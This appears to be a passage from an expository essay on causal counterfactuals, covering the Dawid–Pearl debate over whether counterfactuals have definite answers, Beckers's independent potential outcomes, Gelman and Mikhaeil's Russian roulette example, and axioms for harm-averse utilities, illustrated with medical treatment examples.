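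The proof recovers the model from the agent's choices. Suppose an agent bets on whether it will rain, and wins $1 if the bet is right. Rain normally has an unknown probability p. We now tell the agent that with probability q, someone will seed the clouds and make it rain for certain. The total probability of rain becomes q + (1 − q)p, and an optimal agent switches its bet from "dry" to "rain" when that total reaches one half. If it switches at q = 0.375, p must be 0.2. By repeating this with mixtures of many interventions, Richens and Everitt recover the diagram of causes and the probabilities attached to it.

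A diagram with probabilities belongs on the middle rung of the ladder because it lacks the functions that counterfactuals require. Being robust to changes in a given set of variables therefore doesn't let an agent work out which of two models is right if the models agree about every intervention on those variables, as Equal and Opposite do.

More detailed variables can help a world model learn the right counterfactuals. If some changes in the environment altered how common the allergy was, an agent would have to represent the allergy, not just the severity score, to predict survival on treatment 2. Information about interventions on detailed variables can then determine counterfactuals about coarser ones, just as recording a gene revealed the harm in North and South.

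The theorem doesn't cover that case, because it assumes that the agent's choice doesn't affect the variables its payoff depends on. This assumption holds for a bet on the weather, but not for a treatment that changes whether a patient survives. Once an agent that bet on the weather has seen whether it rained, it can easily work out from the rules of the bet what the other choice would have paid.

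## Are there definite counterfactual facts for a model to get right?

Someone who lost a bet on the weather can work out from the rules what the other bet would have paid. There are no such rules for working out whether a patient who died on a drug would have lived without it. So far we have assumed that this question has an answer, even when no data can reveal it. The statistician Philip Dawid thinks it often has none, and he and Pearl have disagreed about this for a quarter of a century.

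### Does every patient have a hidden type?

Suppose a treatment raises survival from 0.5 to 0.8, and we know nothing else. Pearl explains these rates with a deterministic model like those we built earlier, in which each patient belongs to one of four types, and her type and treatment together determine whether she survives. A patient's type is an example of a response variable. Adding such variables can make any probabilistic model deterministic, at least mathematically. Pearl assumes that one of these deterministic models is true. On this view, the range of possible values for h, the share of patients who would live untreated but die treated, reflects only our ignorance.

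Dawid objects that including a variable in the mathematics doesn't mean that anything in the patient corresponds to it. Pearl once wrote that the value of a response variable may stand for either a person's identity or the characteristics that determine how she responds. Dawid and Vanessa Didelez replied in 2012 that these are very different things. A person's identity is only a label, but if such characteristics existed, anyone who measured them could predict the outcome without error. Dawid sees no scientific reason to assume that such prediction is always possible, and he considers counterfactuals meaningless where it isn't.

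### Should a doctor care about a patient's type?

The dispute flared up again over medical decisions. Mueller and Pearl (2022), in *Personalized Decision Making*, imagine a drug for a deadly disease. In a randomised trial, 49% of treated patients and 21% of untreated patients survive, and the figures are the same for men and women. A survey then finds what happened when people chose for themselves:

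| | Took the drug and survived | Took the drug and died | Avoided the drug and survived | Avoided the drug and died |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 49% | 21% | 21% | 9% |
| Women | 19% | 51% | 21% | 9% |

As with the two hospitals earlier, the trial and the survey together determine the answer. The men who chose the drug and survived account for all 49% who would survive on it, and the men who avoided it and survived account for all 21% who would survive without it. The drug would therefore save 49% of men and kill 21%. Similar reasoning shows that it would save 28% of women and kill none. Mueller and Pearl conclude that a woman should take the drug without hesitation, while a man has cause for concern.

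Dawid and Senn (2023), in *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals*, call this approach "dangerously misguided". They would give the drug to both sexes, because it raises survival by 28 percentage points in each. Suppose a doctor instead treats only when the probability of benefit is more than three times the probability of harm (a harm aversion λ of 2). For men, those probabilities are 49% and 21%, so she leaves them untreated, and 21% of them survive instead of the 49% who would have survived with the drug. *Perspectives on harm in personalized medicine* (2023), by Aaron Sarvet and Mats Stensrud, makes the same objection to counterfactual policies in general, that more people will usually die under them when the outcome is death.

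That is true, but it doesn't settle the matter, because a policy that aims at anything besides survival may result in more deaths. The question is whether avoiding harm justifies those deaths.

In this example, doctors can avoid the choice. If they let men decide for themselves, 70% survive, more than if everyone or no one took the drug. Dawid and Senn don't object to using a patient's intention this way. They point out that whenever trial and survey data together fix the exact probabilities of benefit and harm, anyone who knows a patient's intention can predict with certainty the outcome of at least one option. Doctors can then find the best treatment without counterfactuals, by an ordinary comparison of survival rates within each group, those who want the drug and those who don't.

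*Rejoinder to "Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine"* (Sarvet and Stensrud, 2024) goes further and reports a general result that the two kinds of analysis always agree about harm, so people on both sides will make equivalent decisions in uncontroversial settings. The case of the men whose intentions are on record seems to be such a setting. The case of the two treatments with equal survival rates is not such a setting, because comparing survival rates shows no difference between them.

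Dawid and Senn also doubt that the people in a survey and those in a trial would be similar enough, especially in which treatment they want, for the two sets of data to be combined. In one osteoarthritis trial, patients taking lumiracoxib had different outcomes in the trial's two parts, even though the protocols were nearly identical. Mueller and Pearl's calculation also assumes that a person responds to the drug the same way whether she chose it or was randomly assigned it. They acknowledge that clinical experts rarely rely on this assumption.

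### How coarsening can create chance

In *Causal Counterfactuals Reconsidered*, Beckers (2025) proposes a compromise between Dawid and Pearl. He agrees with Dawid that models should contain only realistic variables, but thinks, like Pearl, that counterfactuals can still have definite probabilities. Realistic variables stand for actual properties of the world, and every combination of their values must make sense.

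He first shows that adding realistic variables can't always make a model deterministic, even if the world is. Suppose a quantity X takes whole values from 1 to 100, all equally likely, and nature makes no finer distinctions. Another quantity, Y, always equals X. A coarse model replaces X with a variable Z that records only whether X is above 40. When X is 40 or less, Y could be any whole number from 1 to 40, so in the coarse model Y depends partly on chance.

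To remove the chance, we would need a second variable, W, that determines Y together with Z. Y has 60 possible values when X is above 40, so W needs at least 60 values. But every combination of Z and W must make sense, so W must have just as many values when X is 40 or below, where only 40 distinct states exist. At least one of those states would have to be split into states that don't differ in any real way, so no realistic W exists.

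The result depends on which variables the modeller chooses. If Z recorded whether X was above 50, W could be the position of X within its half, from 1 to 50, and the model would be deterministic again. The modeller could also keep X. Beckers expects the reply that we should choose variables more carefully, but he says nobody has a criterion for this that doesn't presuppose the answer.

Coarsening can also make a model violate the Markov condition. This condition holds that once we know a variable's direct causes, only its own effects can give us more information about it. Suppose a third quantity, A, also equals X. If all we know is that X is at most 40, the probability that Y is 10 is 1/40. If we then learn that A is 10, Y must be 10 too, even though A isn't an effect of Y. Beckers's account of counterfactuals requires the Markov condition, so it doesn't cover such a model.

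### Independent potential outcomes

Beckers restricts his account to models that are also causally complete, meaning that once we know the modelled causes, no other cause makes a difference. In such a model, his method for finding the probability of a counterfactual has three steps:

1. For each variable and each combination of values of its direct causes, introduce a separate potential outcome, with the probability that the model assigns.
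2. Treat all these potential outcomes as independent of one another.
3. When something happens, update only the potential outcome for the causes that were actually present. Leave the others as they were.

For example, suppose that treatment is the only cause of survival in a complete model, and that half of untreated patients survive. A patient dies on treatment, and we ask for the probability that she would have lived without it. Her death gives no information about her untreated outcome, so the answer is the survival rate of untreated patients, 0.5. Pearl's method would allow any probability from 0 to 1.

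Beckers defends independence by arguing that only one potential outcome ever corresponds to anything real, and that the others are devices for calculation. On this view, a correlation between them would have no basis in the world.

Sainyam Galhotra and Joseph Halpern reached the same result in 2024 by a different method. They start from Pearl's types, each of which is a list of potential outcomes, and set the probability of each type to the product of the probabilities of its outcomes. If the survival rate is 0.5 without treatment and 0.8 with it, the share who live only if untreated is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10. Beckers proves that the two methods give the same answer for every counterfactual. Both treat the potential outcomes in a type as independent.

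Dawid suggested this assumption in 2000 for cases where a model includes every relevant cause. Beckers also published an earlier version of his account, which gives the same answers as the new one for common quantities such as expected harm and the probability of necessity, but not for some unusual ones. Suppose an untreated patient died, and we ask for the probability that treatment would have led to both her survival and her death. The new version gives 0, while the earlier one treats survival and death as separate draws and gives 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16.

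### What is missing from the model of treatment 1?

If we take a disease model containing only treatment and survival to be complete, the expected harm is therefore 0.10 for either treatment. A program that draws a new random number for each action gives the same figure, which is correct for treatment 2 but not for treatment 1.

To get zero for treatment 1, we must add robustness, the ability to recover from the disease untreated. Robust patients always survive on treatment 1, and the others always die untreated, so no patient would live untreated but die on treatment 1. We can leave resistance to treatment 1 and the allergy to treatment 2 to chance, because robustness alone determines whether a patient would survive untreated.

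A partial measure of robustness gives an answer in between. Suppose a blood test identifies robustness correctly in 90% of patients of each kind. Among those who test positive, 90% survive untreated and 4% die on treatment 1, so assuming independence gives a harm of 0.9 × 0.04 = 0.036. Among those who test negative, 10% survive untreated and 36% die on treatment 1, so the harm is also 0.1 × 0.36 = 0.036.

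| Causes in the model besides treatment | Expected harm of treatment 1 | Expected harm of treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Result of the blood test | 0.036 | 0.10 |
| Robustness | 0 | 0.10 |

Researchers who believed their model was complete at any of these stages would report an exact figure for harm, but for treatment 1 the first two figures would be wrong. Finding another variable that predicts survival would show them that their model is incomplete. But neither a failed search nor survival rates alone can show that no such variable exists.

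Beckers accepts that completeness is hard to establish and says his account is most useful for systems built by people, such as computer programs and manufacturing processes. He has applied it to large language models, which generate text partly at random. A computer produces this randomness with a deterministic number generator, so rerunning the program with the same random numbers would give a definite answer about what it would have written. Beckers regards the generator as an implementation detail and leaves it out. Even for a program, then, whether a model is complete depends on what we take it to represent.

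His account is also in tension with his own example of coarsening. Suppose a patient's survival depends on one factor with three equally common values, low, medium and high, which can't be subdivided. Patients with a low or medium value live whether or not they get the treatment, and patients with a high value die either way. A coarse model records only whether the value is low. We can't complete it with a realistic variable that separates medium from high, because that variable would also have to split the low value in two. Among patients whose value isn't low, half survive with treatment and half without, so independence implies that 25% of them would live without the treatment but die with it, even though the treatment actually has no effect on anyone.

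Beckers considers taking counterfactuals from the detailed model in such cases but sets the idea aside. He says that a deterministic model may not exist, and that everyday concepts such as inflation or civil war are too vague to map onto one. It can also be unclear which detailed intervention a coarse one stands for. None of these problems arises here, because we know the detailed model and haven't coarsened the treatment. If he replied that the coarse model is incomplete because it omits part of the factor, his example of coarsening wouldn't show that a complete model can involve chance. His account is more convincing where no deterministic model underlies the coarse one.

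### Two revolvers

If outcomes really are matters of chance, counting harm person by person may be a mistake. In *Russian roulette*, Gelman and Mikhaeil (2025) ask us to choose between a six-chamber revolver and a seven-chamber one, each loaded with one bullet. We must spin the cylinder and fire at ourselves once. The seven-chamber revolver is obviously better.

Suppose we start with the six-chamber revolver and score switching at 0.5 points for a life saved and −1 point for a death caused, which is equivalent to a harm aversion of 1. If the two spins are independent, switching saves us with probability 1/6 × 6/7 = 6/42 and kills us with probability 5/6 × 1/7 = 5/42. The expected score is 0.5 × 6/42 − 5/42 = −1/21, so under this rule we should keep the more dangerous revolver.

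Gelman and Mikhaeil blame the assumption that each person has a fixed outcome for each revolver. They propose treating these outcomes as random, which they call stochastic potential outcomes, and applying the rule to the probability of survival with each revolver. Switching raises that probability from 5/6 to 6/7, so its score is 0.5 × (6/7 − 5/6) = 1/84, and the rule now recommends it.

They don't think we should always average first. Suppose two antidotes to a deadly snakebite fail only in people with certain genetic conditions. The first fails in 1/6 of people and the second, independently, in 1/7. The numbers are the same as before, but switching antidotes would now kill particular people whom the first would have saved, so a rule against causing harm makes more sense.

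A fixed trait may still be irrelevant, though. If a company has to lose either the customers whose Social Security numbers are divisible by 6 or those whose numbers are divisible by 7, the numbers determine who leaves but provide no other information about the customers. Gelman and Mikhaeil suggest it could make sense to treat this as chance.

Under their method, if the model contains only treatment and survival, each of the two treatments raises everyone's chance of survival from 0.5 to 0.8, so neither does any harm. Beckers's account, applied to the same model, gives an expected harm of 0.10 for both. The two approaches can assign the same probability to every combination of outcomes and still differ on whether someone is harmed when she has bad luck with the treatment but would have had good luck without it.

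Once the model includes robustness, both approaches give the same expected harm, 0.10 for treatment 2 and 0 for treatment 1. The figure for treatment 2 is 0.10 because half of all patients are robust and the treatment lowers their chance of survival from 1 to 0.8. Under either approach, the model captures the doctors' reason for preferring treatment 1 only if it records who is robust.

Koch and colleagues object that averaging first doesn't always give a unique answer. The rule for the revolvers originally applied to outcomes of 0 or 1, and many formulas agree on those values but not on the probabilities in between. One of them is 0.5 × (1 − y0) × y1 − y0 × (1 − y1), where y0 is survival with six chambers and y1 with seven. With y0 = 5/6 and y1 = 6/7, it gives −1/21 again. They also show that, under mild conditions, averaging first in a choice between two options leads to the same recommendation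 as some rule that ignores counterfactuals. That seems to be an advantage in the revolver case, but it means the method can preserve a concern about harm only by distinguishing between kinds of people, as in the snakebite case.

### Can a preference about counterfactuals be rational?

Gelman and Mikhaeil also argue that utilities that depend on unrealised outcomes violate the classical axioms of rational choice. Someone whose choices violate these axioms may be vulnerable to a "money pump", a series of trades that each look attractive but together leave her worse off.

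Koch and colleagues reply that this depends on what the preferences are about. In their framework, a decision-maker ranks probability distributions over the decision together with its outcome and the outcomes that every other decision would have had. One such distribution might describe giving treatment 2 to everyone in a population where 10% would live only if untreated. For any such distributions p, q and r, the axioms are:

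- **Completeness.** She prefers p to q, prefers q to p, or is indifferent between them.
- **Transitivity.** If she ranks p at least as high as q, and q at least as high as r, she ranks p at least as high as r.
- **Independence.** If she prefers p to q, she also prefers a lottery between p and r to a lottery between q and r with the same odds.
- **Continuity.** If she prefers p to q and q to r, some lottery between p and r is better than q, and another is worse than q.

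Her preferences satisfy these axioms if and only if she ranks the distributions by the expected value of some counterfactual utility. The utility is unique except for the choice of zero point and unit. This is von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem from 1944, applied to a richer description of outcomes.

Koch and colleagues then consider two further axioms. If the decision-maker is indifferent to what would have happened under other decisions, she has an ordinary utility that depends only on the decision and the actual outcome. If she is indifferent only to how the potential outcomes are correlated, her utility is additive in the sense described earlier. Someone who maximises harm-penalized utility satisfies the first four axioms but neither of these two.

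The richer description can also explain choices that otherwise look irrational. In a well-known experiment, most people preferred a certain $3,000 to an 80% chance of $4,000, but preferred a 20% chance of $4,000 to a 25% chance of $3,000. If we describe the options only by their payouts, these choices violate independence, because the second pair is the first pair with every chance of winning divided by four. Koch and colleagues show that a strong aversion to regret can explain both choices. Someone who turns down the certain $3,000 may get nothing and know exactly what she gave up. In the second pair, she may get nothing whichever option she picks, and missing $4,000 is worse than missing $3,000.

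Koch and colleagues give a similar answer to Sawant and Stensrud's circular ranking of tuberculosis treatments. Each step of the circle compares two treatments, and choosing strong antibiotics over no treatment is a different prospect from choosing them over weak antibiotics. They recommend that a doctor with all three options use a single utility that takes all three potential outcomes into account. This always gives a consistent ranking, but the ranking of two options can depend on a third that nobody chooses.

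The theorem shows that a concern for harm can be coherent. It doesn't show that people should have one, which Koch and colleagues say isn't for statisticians to decide. Coherence is also easier to achieve when we describe outcomes in more detail, because two choices that look inconsistent can turn out to involve different outcomes.

The theorem also does not answer Dawid's objection. It assumes that each decision comes with a joint distribution of potential outcomes, whereas Sarvet and Stensrud object that a counterfactual framework commits policymakers to "an unverifiable metaphysics". The axioms are equally compatible with Pearl's hidden types and with Beckers's independent outcomes, which can lead to different decisions. Suppose two doctors who have read the same trials and satisfy all four axioms must choose between treatment 1 and no treatment, and both have a harm aversion of 4. One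 accepts the table of eight units, gives treatment 1 a score of 0.8 and treats her patients. The other believes that only treatment and chance affect survival. She gives treatment 1 a score of 0.8 − 4 × 0.10 = 0.4, which is below the 0.5 for no treatment, so she does not treat hers.
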